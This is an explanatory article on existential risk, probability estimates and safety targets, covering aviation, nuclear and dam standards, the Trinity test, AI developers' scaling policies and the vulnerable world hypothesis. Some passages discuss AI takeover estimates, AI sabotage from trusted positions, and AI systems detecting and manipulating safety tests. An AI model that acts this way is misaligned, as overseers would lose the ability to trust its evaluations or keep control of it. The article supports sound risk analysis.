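# Existential risk from technology developed without a safety target, and estimates of its probability

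## What existential risk is and what a probability of it means

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. It could kill everyone, cause a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or leave the world permanently in a bad state. Existential risk is the possibility of such an event, or its probability over a stated period. For most of history, the only known sources of this risk were natural ones such as asteroids. People have added new sources since the first nuclear test in 1945, and researchers in the field now worry most about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, above all, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them estimate the probability of a catastrophe. For AI, a person's own estimate of the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster is often called p(doom). People often quote these figures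 without saying which disaster they mean or by when, so the same figure can mean very different things.

### Definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover ("endurable" risks) or not ("terminal" ones). A car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

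The 2002 paper divided the possible outcomes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In 2013 Bostrom gave the classes plainer names and tied them to "technological maturity", the point at which a civilization has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. With examples from the earlier paper, they are roughly these:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. Someone might give a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) a mathematical problem, and the machine might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculator.
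- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse after using up the coal, oil and minerals that are easy to reach, and find no way back up.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a form that wastes nearly everything that was possible. A small group in control of the first superintelligence could impose its own narrow values on the world.
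- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them, for instance in a race to colonize space that rewards whoever spends everything on further expansion.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This destruction can be extinction, unrecoverable collapse, or unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". These categories describe the world that results, whereas Bostrom's also depend on when the catastrophe happens. Humanity dying out a thousand years after reaching maturity would count as extinction for Ord and subsequent ruination for Bostrom. The difference hardly matters for estimates about the present century.

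The word "potential" causes more trouble. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries out the reading on which it means the best future that is still possible. Imagine a worldwide dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but with a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential at all. Greaves rejects that result and measures the loss in expected value: the average value of all the possible futures, with each one counting in proportion to its probability. Let V(now) be the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) its expected value if event C happens, and V(X) its expected value if humanity painlessly dies out at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

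V(now) − V(C) > α × (V(now) − V(X))

where α is some large fraction. Greaves mentions 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose that life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction, and that an overthrow would restore everything. The takeover then destroys 99% of the value at stake, which is above either threshold.

Existential catastrophe therefore overlaps with extinction but is not the same thing. Collapse and dystopia can be existential catastrophes even though they leave people alive. Extinction counts only if it is premature, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life. It also would not be a disaster in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species whose members lived equally good lives.

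The threshold for a global catastrophe is much lower, and authors define it differently. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. Covid-19, which killed more than 25 million people according to Ord's *The Precipice Revisited*, meets the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one. Even the 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, did not reach the higher threshold. The main forecasting studies of the subject use a version of the higher threshold, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within about five years.

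Vold and Harris (2021) found in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* that most scholars count extinction as an existential risk but do not agree on a precise definition. Some also count the collapse of global civilization or suffering on an astronomical scale.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that a pandemic kills 99% of humanity, leaving some 80 million people. This would be the worst event in history and a global catastrophe by any threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. Whether they would rebuild is mostly a question of fact. Bostrom worries that a primitive society would lack easily available resources, but notes that surviving records of past technology would help. The survivors could also die out later. Vold and Harris give the example of nuclear war, in which the explosions are unlikely to reach everyone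 but ruined land and scarcity could kill the rest over a number of years. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the probability that humanity never recovers separately from the probability of the pandemic. With a 5% chance of the pandemic and a 10% chance that humanity never recovers from it, the existential risk from this source is 0.5%.

The verdict does depend on a less visible value judgment, that a delay of centuries is tolerable in the long run. Bostrom concedes that someone who defines a desirable future in terms of people now alive would draw the line elsewhere, because those people would lose everything in a long delay.

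A tyranny that never ends is an existential catastrophe on both Bostrom's definition and Ord's, even if it kills nobody. This again rests on a value judgment, that life under the regime is bad enough, but few people would dispute that about a cruel regime. Greaves expects even many people who doubt that extinction would be very bad to agree. Whether a regime will never end is harder to judge. In a case that Greaves calls secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world and people organize a resistance, but only the inner circle knows that advanced AI has already made the regime permanent. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that a later discovery of the lock-in would be evidence that it had happened. This complicates forecasting, because nobody living under such a regime could ever observe that it lasts forever.

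The third case is a comfortable world that AI systems run permanently. People are healthy, rich and at leisure, but they can no longer change the direction of their civilization. Even if all the facts were known, people would still disagree about how much has been lost. The answer depends on how much self-government is worth, whether the AI systems have experiences and whether those go well, and how much better the future could have been. If someone thinks that this world has 30% of the value that the future now promises, counting extinction as zero, the loss is 70%. That is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%.

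Human control is not obviously essential. Greaves argues that being replaced by artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans matter. The forum essay *Are existential risks just about humanity?* likewise interprets Ord's definition as covering humanity's descendants as well as *Homo sapiens*. But *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) counts disempowerment by a "valueless" superintelligence as a failure to survive, even if humans live on. The comfortable world is hard to classify because it contains good human lives. It would probably not meet the definition in Forethought's *Better Futures*, which requires a near-total loss of value this century.

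Middling futures of this sort are also a problem for the concept of existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, but objects that they do not divide so neatly. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, another forum essay, criticizes the vocabulary as biased and ambiguous. The criticism is understandable, since on some theories of value, a civilization that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies, but never settles other worlds, has suffered an existential catastrophe. Whether extinction has occurred is a matter of fact, although whether it would be bad, and how bad, still depends on one's ethics.

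### Frequency, credence and calibration

A probability of existential catastrophe is usually a credence, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes that the event will happen. A probability can also be a frequency. A fair die lands on three in about one throw out of six, and anyone can check this by throwing it many times. Nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction, and Vold and Harris conclude that claims about how or when such unprecedented events might occur are subjective and impossible to verify empirically.

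Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still calls the test the first human-made existential risk, because people at the time had reason to give the disaster some probability and could only decide based on what they knew.

A credence can therefore fall without any change in the world. Ord's estimate of the danger from climate change fell after 2020 for two reasons. Humanity's emissions had moved away from the worst projected path, partly because of deliberate action, and this reduced the danger itself. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowered his estimate without making anyone safer. Ord writes that people sometimes discover that the risks "always were" lower or higher.

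Credences are still open to criticism. Greaves distinguishes a person's actual credence from the evidential probability, the credence that the available evidence supports. Two people can therefore argue about whether 10% is too high without waiting for the outcome.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events they rate at 10% happen about one time in ten, and events they rate at 70% happen about seven times in ten. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist in The Conversation, contrasts calibration with discrimination, the ability to rank outcomes from more to less likely. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. For example, in a city with 61 rainy days a year, someone who forecasts a one-in-six chance of rain every morning is almost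 perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help people decide when to carry an umbrella because they are the same on rainy and dry days.

The article finds no basis for calling Ord's estimate, a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, well calibrated. That is right, and it applies to any single estimate of an unrepeatable event, because calibration is a property of a long record of estimates. The article also suggests reading credences as little more than a ranking, which discards too much information. Someone with a credence of 10% regards odds of 9 to 1 against as fair, while someone with a credence of 1% regards 99 to 1 as fair. Both might rank AI above asteroids, but they would have reason to spend very different sums on preventing a disaster.

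### What a complete estimate contains

An estimate is complete only if it specifies the event, the cause, the period and the assumptions. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents figures that show how much depends on each. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), estimates a 22% probability of an AI takeover, a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity has irreversibly "messed up" its future within the same ten years. A journalist could report any of these three figures as Christiano's p(doom).

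Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from an AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. Since the probability of takeover is 22%, most people survive at least the first ten years in about half of the takeover scenarios. The largest figure is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for deaths without a takeover, and 15 for other failures such as a permanent dystopia.

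The ten-year period begins when AI becomes powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, so the figure is not tied to calendar dates. The takeover estimate covers a longer period. It includes 7 percentage points for the case in which the AI that humans build does not take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover eventually follows. It is sensible to date a slow disaster from the point of no return, which may come long before the last effects.

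An estimate that depends on an assumption is conditional. For example, a person might give a 10% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives by 2040. If they think there is a 50% chance of it arriving by then, this scenario contributes 5 percentage points to their unconditional estimate. Other common conditions are that AI advances quickly or that nobody does any safety work.

### From yearly risk to risk per century

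Periods are the easiest thing to convert. If the risk is the same every year, call it r. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. The total risk P over the period is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

and, in the other direction, r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For one in six per century this gives r = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18% a year. For 10% in a decade, r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1% a year.

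| Stated risk | Per year | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six per century | 0.18% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 10% per decade | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| 10% per century | 0.105% | 1.05% | 10% |

Multiplying the risk per period by the number of periods gives roughly the right total for small risks, but not for large ones. A 10% risk in each of ten decades does not make a catastrophe certain, because a catastrophe in a later decade requires survival through the earlier ones. Small risks still accumulate. At 0.18% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years is 84%. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, points out that even a very low but stable yearly risk practically guarantees a catastrophe, given enough time. Lasting safety therefore requires a yearly risk that keeps falling, or one so low that the total risk stays small over the whole future.

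The yearly figure is an average, which can be misleading for a new technology. If the whole one-in-six risk were spread evenly over the twenty years around the arrival of a dangerous invention, the risk in each of those years would be about 0.9%, five times the average for the century, and the risk in the other eighty years would be zero.

An engineer and an economist may both say that the risk from AI is 10%, but the engineer means over the next ten years and the economist means over the next hundred. If both assume a constant risk, the engineer's estimate implies a yearly risk of about 1% and the economist's about 0.1%. Their estimates can also differ by a factor of ten over the same century if they mean different things by risk. The engineer may mean existential catastrophe, while the economist means any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. If the economist expects only one in ten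 such disasters to end humanity's prospects for good, the economist's estimate for existential catastrophe by that route is 1%.

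## What a safety target is and what it means to build without one

A safety target is a limit on the probability of a stated harm, fixed in advance, that the makers of a technology must show they meet before they build or use it. It also includes an accepted way of showing this and a consequence for failing to. For example, a town might require anyone who builds a chemical plant to show that the chance of a fatal leak is below one in 100,000 a year, and refuse a permit otherwise. The town needs the number to judge whether the plant is safe enough, and the power to refuse a permit to enforce the limit.

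A developer is building without a safety target if no level of risk would make it stop. Such a developer can still care a great deal about safety and work to make its technology less dangerous, but neither determines how much risk is too much. Halving the risk of a disaster is valuable, for example, but the remaining risk could be one in a million or one in ten.

AI companies often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger precautions. For example, a company may require extra protection once an AI system can help a novice make a biological weapon. The threshold determines when the precautions begin, but not how much risk is acceptable once they are in place.

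### Targets in aviation, nuclear power and civil engineering

US regulations require that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable", and that no single failure can cause one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains how manufacturers can comply. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Milder failures may happen more often:

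| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of the total, which is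 one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has kept this target because the safety of aircraft in service has been acceptable.

Nuclear regulators have set safety targets relative to the other risks people face. Under one objective of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that the average person living near a plant faces from all other accidents. If other accidents kill five in 10,000 people a year, the limit is five in 10 million. A second objective applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. The NRC set these objectives in a policy statement, which was not a regulation but influenced later regulatory decisions.

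Nuclear operators also need targets for specific failures in the plant. Behrens and Özcan's cross-industry comparison of safety rules, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, reports that American operators must show a risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and a risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter. The unit matters as much here as it does for existential risk, because 400 reactors exactly at the American limit would together have a damaged core about every 25 years on average.

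Britain relies less on numbers. Operators there must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than the benefit justifies, and they must convince the regulator that they have reached that point. The system is demanding, though it is not mainly built on a fixed maximum risk. The remaining risk depends on how much safety costs, so it may differ between plants.

Civil engineers set limits per year or over the life of a structure. American bridge designers aim for a chance of about 1 in 4,300 that a main structural part fails to carry its load during 75 years. Dutch flood standards are meant to keep each person's yearly risk of drowning in a flood behind a dike below 1 in 100,000 by 2050. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many dams in the American West, sets a stricter guideline when more people are in danger. Over much of the range, a dam failure that would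 kill 1,000 people has to be ten times less likely than one that would kill 100.

The United States had no safety guidelines for federal dams until 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. Behrens and Özcan find that high-risk industries often got their risk thresholds surprisingly late, after an accident caught the public's attention.

### How a manufacturer shows that it meets the target

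Manufacturers work backwards from possible disasters because they can't test an airliner for a billion hours, which would take a single aircraft about 114,000 years. They list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and rate how bad each failure would be. For a catastrophic failure, they can draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the failure to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Engineers know from tests and service how often the parts fail, and the tree shows them how to combine those rates.

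Suppose that an aircraft crashes if it loses all its hydraulic power, and that it has three hydraulic systems, any one of which is enough. Each system fails in one flight hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail in the same hour is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

which just meets the target. Now suppose that the pipes of all three systems run through the same part of the tail, and that a fire breaks out there and cuts them once in a million flight hours. The probability of a crash is then about one in a million, a thousand times too high. The multiplication was correct, but the assumption of independence was false. The rule against catastrophes with a single cause guards against this mistake, and one of the methods that the FAA describes is to go through the aircraft zone by zone, looking for equipment that could fail together.

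The FAA generally does not accept a calculation on its own. Manufacturers also have to justify their data and assumptions, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, as may be the case for a new kind of system, they have to build in extra caution or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty.

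The FAA's safety target for aircraft covers only part of the danger. The FAA does not think it feasible to put numbers on pilots' errors, and it states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. The figures are used to assess equipment with known failure rates, in a machine whose possible failures engineers can list fairly completely. For a new kind of technology, engineers may have neither known failure rates nor a fairly complete list of possible failures.

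### The Trinity test

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb were in this position. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist Horgan, includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe recalled how they came to worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942, in a group of perhaps eight physicists at Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more energy and heat the air nearby, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the matter to a superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely".

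Los Alamos later gave the question to Emil Konopinski, who wrote a report on it with Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The report dates from 1946, after the Trinity test of July 1945, so it may not match exactly what the physicists relied on at the time. Bethe insisted that the answer was clear before the test.

A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy, which the resulting particles share with the electrons around them. The electrons radiate this energy away, and because air is transparent to the radiation, most of it escapes without heating the next region. Wherever the three physicists lacked data, they chose the assumption that made ignition easier. For instance, in one version of the calculation they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide.

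Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb far larger than any then under consideration. With a bomb of that size, electrons would also have lost energy by colliding with light.

A safety factor is a margin, not a probability. A ratio of 1.6 means that, if the physics is right, the air would lose 60% more energy than it gained, but it does not measure how likely the physics is to be wrong. The three physicists conceded that the air might conceivably burn in some less simple way. They called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

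The story nevertheless acquired a probability in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had exceeded "approximately three in one million", but the figure was slightly lower and the work went on. If this is true, the Manhattan Project had a safety target for an existential catastrophe, with a harm, a limit, a method and a consequence.

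The evidence for it is poor. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds nothing in the 1946 report that could be used to derive a probability. When Kent, a physicist, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier given a different explanation, writing that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

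Kent thinks that Compton probably did make the statement, because he would have wanted to correct such a damaging report if it were false. This is weak support, because Compton may have felt no need to respond to an article that, as Kent also notes, caused no controversy. Later accounts have added errors and contradictions. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure, and Nautilus dates Oppenheimer's visit to Compton to July 1943, while Bethe remembered it as 1942. It seems more likely that Compton or Buck supplied the number years afterwards than that anyone used it as a limit during the war. The number is the source of the term "Compton constant", the physicist Max Tegmark's name for the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence.

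Without that figure, Trinity is a case of careful safety work with no documented target. There is no record that anyone decided beforehand how sure the physicists needed to be, and the people who judged the argument were the ones building the bomb. Bethe would have replied that no target was needed, since ignition was "simply impossible" and an impossible event meets any limit on risk. He was right about the physics, but Bethe (1946) also called public concern about a chain reaction in air or water "very well taken", and not everyone at the test shared his certainty. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw a flash that lasted longer than he expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

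Kent argues that society should agree on acceptable limits on risk well before any potentially catastrophic experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should debate whether it meets them. His main example is a later particle collider, for which physicists first calculated bounds on the risk and then declared them reassuring.

### What AI developers use instead

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, first published a framework for catastrophic risk in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the framework matched levels of capability to the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarized this as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable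 levels". The commitment specified a harm to avoid and a consequence if protections were not ready, but it did not define "acceptable" with a number.

The version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four capability thresholds. They concern AI systems that could

- give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons;
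- replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
- commit sabotage, from a position of trust and wide access, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automate or dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself.

At each of four capability thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause or enable a catastrophe, but it does not set a maximum probability of one. The numbers in the thresholds measure ability. For example, a model crosses the last threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

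For the first threshold, the argument has to show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Suppose that access to a model raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. One reviewer might call the increase insignificant, while another might calculate that, for a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, it amounts to about 5,000 expected deaths a year. Replacing "significantly" with a numerical limit would settle the disagreement. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

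The consequence has also become weaker. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Some further commitments apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also publishes risk reports, which estimate the overall risk and explain whether the company believes the benefits justify it. It aims to have outside experts review these reports.

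The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also use capability thresholds, and neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closer to requiring a target. Developers who sign it have to define tiers of risk and decide in advance which ones they will accept, but they choose the levels themselves.

Behrens and Özcan compare AI with four older industries (nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals). The main difference they find is that in the older industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to demonstrate that they meet it, while AI companies have mostly governed themselves. Governments have begun to legislate on AI, but GovAI notes that the laws in California, New York and the EU build on the companies' own frameworks.

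AI developers have a respectable reason for not setting a numerical safety target. A limit of one in a million would be meaningless without a way to check it, and nobody could currently show that an advanced AI system meets it. A fault tree needs known failure rates and a fairly complete list of possible failures. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become able to detect and manipulate tests, so even the evidence about their safety could be unreliable. In aviation, however, a manufacturer that cannot show its aircraft meets the target has to add caution until the case is convincing or go without a certificate. An AI developer in that position can still go ahead if it judges its own argument strong enough, unless a law or an outside body prevents it.

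## The general argument that unguided technological development is dangerous

A technology built without a safety target could still turn out to be safe. The argument that people should not count on this applies to technology in general, and it has five premises:

1. If technological development continues, it will reach technologies that can cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The properties that make a technology powerful do not by themselves make it safe.
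3. Developers bear too little of the possible harm to supply enough safety of their own accord.
4. Trial and error, the usual way of making technology safer, fails when the first failure may be the last.
5. Nobody can undo the damage afterwards.

If all five premises are true, continued development carries a serious risk of existential catastrophe unless someone guides it, for instance by setting safety targets. The argument includes no estimate of the risk, so one person who accepts every premise could put it at 1% for this century and another at 50%.

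Engineered pathogens illustrate the argument. Suppose that biologists learn to design viruses that spread easily and kill most of the people they infect. The same tools can be used to make vaccines or to make these viruses. A company that sells the tools profits from every sale but would pay only a tiny share of the cost of a pandemic. Once a virus is spreading around the world, the laboratory that made it cannot withdraw it, and the loss would be permanent if the survivors never rebuilt.

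### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck because people have not been especially careful.

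Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would be enough to make one. Any government that understood the danger would have to ban physics research without explaining why, and the secret would still get out. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and only later research showed how hard it was to make a bomb.

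The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, continued development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which the present one has:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and almost universally condemned.
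- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when their security is at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". It does not have to be large to be dangerous. If one person in a million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide.

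He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- Easy mass destruction (type 1): the technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to devastate civilization.
- Incentives for the powerful (type 2a): states or other powerful actors can devastate civilization and have a reason to do it. During the Cold War, missile submarines that could survive an attack made a surprise strike less attractive. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have struck first out of fear of the other.
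- Incentives for everyone (type 2b): very many people gain from an action that does a little harm, and the harms add up. Climate change would be an example if current emissions were going to warm the planet by 15°C or more.
- Hidden danger (type 0): the technology devastates civilization by accident, even though everyone involved cooperated and thought it worth using.

Engineered pathogens could be a type 1 vulnerability even if they were fairly hard to make. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but civilization would probably fall within a few years if it were a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, because only one group would have to succeed.

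Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so his hypothesis could be true without any technology causing an existential catastrophe. He also defines a stricter version for existential risk. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems right, and it means that the first premise is too strong as it stands, because thought experiments show that a black ball is conceivable, but nobody has shown that development "will" reach one. Still, a serious chance of reaching one is enough to make unguided development dangerous.

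Critics can reply that technology has lowered most of the risks people face. Vaccines, better harvests and early warning of disease have made life far safer, and Bostrom himself calls the overall effect of invention overwhelmingly positive. Defenses against new dangers also improve, so people today might have a vaccine within months against a virus that would have wiped out a medieval population. This reply challenges the first premise, because a technology can cause an existential catastrophe only if nothing else people have invented by then can stop it.

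It is a good reason not to assume that every powerful weapon is a black ball. But the risks that technology has lowered are mostly ordinary ones, such as hunger and infection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes have less than one chance in 870,000 of ending humanity in any year, or about one in 8,700 per century. Technology could not have reduced existential risk by much, because there was so little of it to begin with. (How much humanity's survival so far can prove is a separate, statistical question.)

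Bostrom's remedy is much more controversial than his hypothesis. He argues that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance could protect against black balls in general, and describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors all day. The system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output, but it would also be well suited to maintaining a permanent tyranny. Bostrom says almost nothing about such drawbacks and leaves them to a fuller evaluation, so one can accept his hypothesis without accepting his remedy.

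### Power without safety

A technology often has to be safe to be useful, which is a reason to doubt the second premise. For example, people wouldn't buy tickets for an airliner that crashed every week. But this pressure reduces only the dangers that users notice and face themselves. It does little to prevent rare disasters or disasters that mostly harm other people.

Developers can also know enough to make something work without knowing what else it will do. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a new hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in it would react. Both did, and the force was 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that physicists made their mistake in this calculation rather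 than the one about whether the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere.

### Races and lone actors

Developers would die in any human extinction they caused, but their fear of dying produces far less caution than the total harm would justify. Suppose a developer would accept a 1% chance of dying in return for enormous wealth. If the technology exposes everyone to the same chance, the expected number of deaths is 80 million.

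Competition makes this worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first powerful AI, and they note that the model also fits other technologies where finishing first is a large advantage. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

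Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, and the race is worth 0.51 × 0.99, or about 0.505, to that team. The rival has the same reason to cut, and both continue until safety reaches 0.5, where the added risk of disaster from a further cut would cancel the added chance of winning. The probability of disaster is then 50%, and the race is worth 0.25 to each team, half its value when both choose complete safety.

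With n teams, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. For μ = 1 this gives:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skimping on safety. The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two hostile teams, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

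The results depend heavily on enmity. If a disaster would kill the winners too, few people would think a rival's success just as bad, and two teams take no risk at an enmity of 0.5. But fear can raise enmity to dangerous levels. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. Its leaders might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Hitler would get one first. The model also assumes that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by choosing s = 1, whereas a real team might take every precaution it knew of and still cause a disaster. The percentages therefore help identify what makes a race more dangerous, but they are not forecasts.

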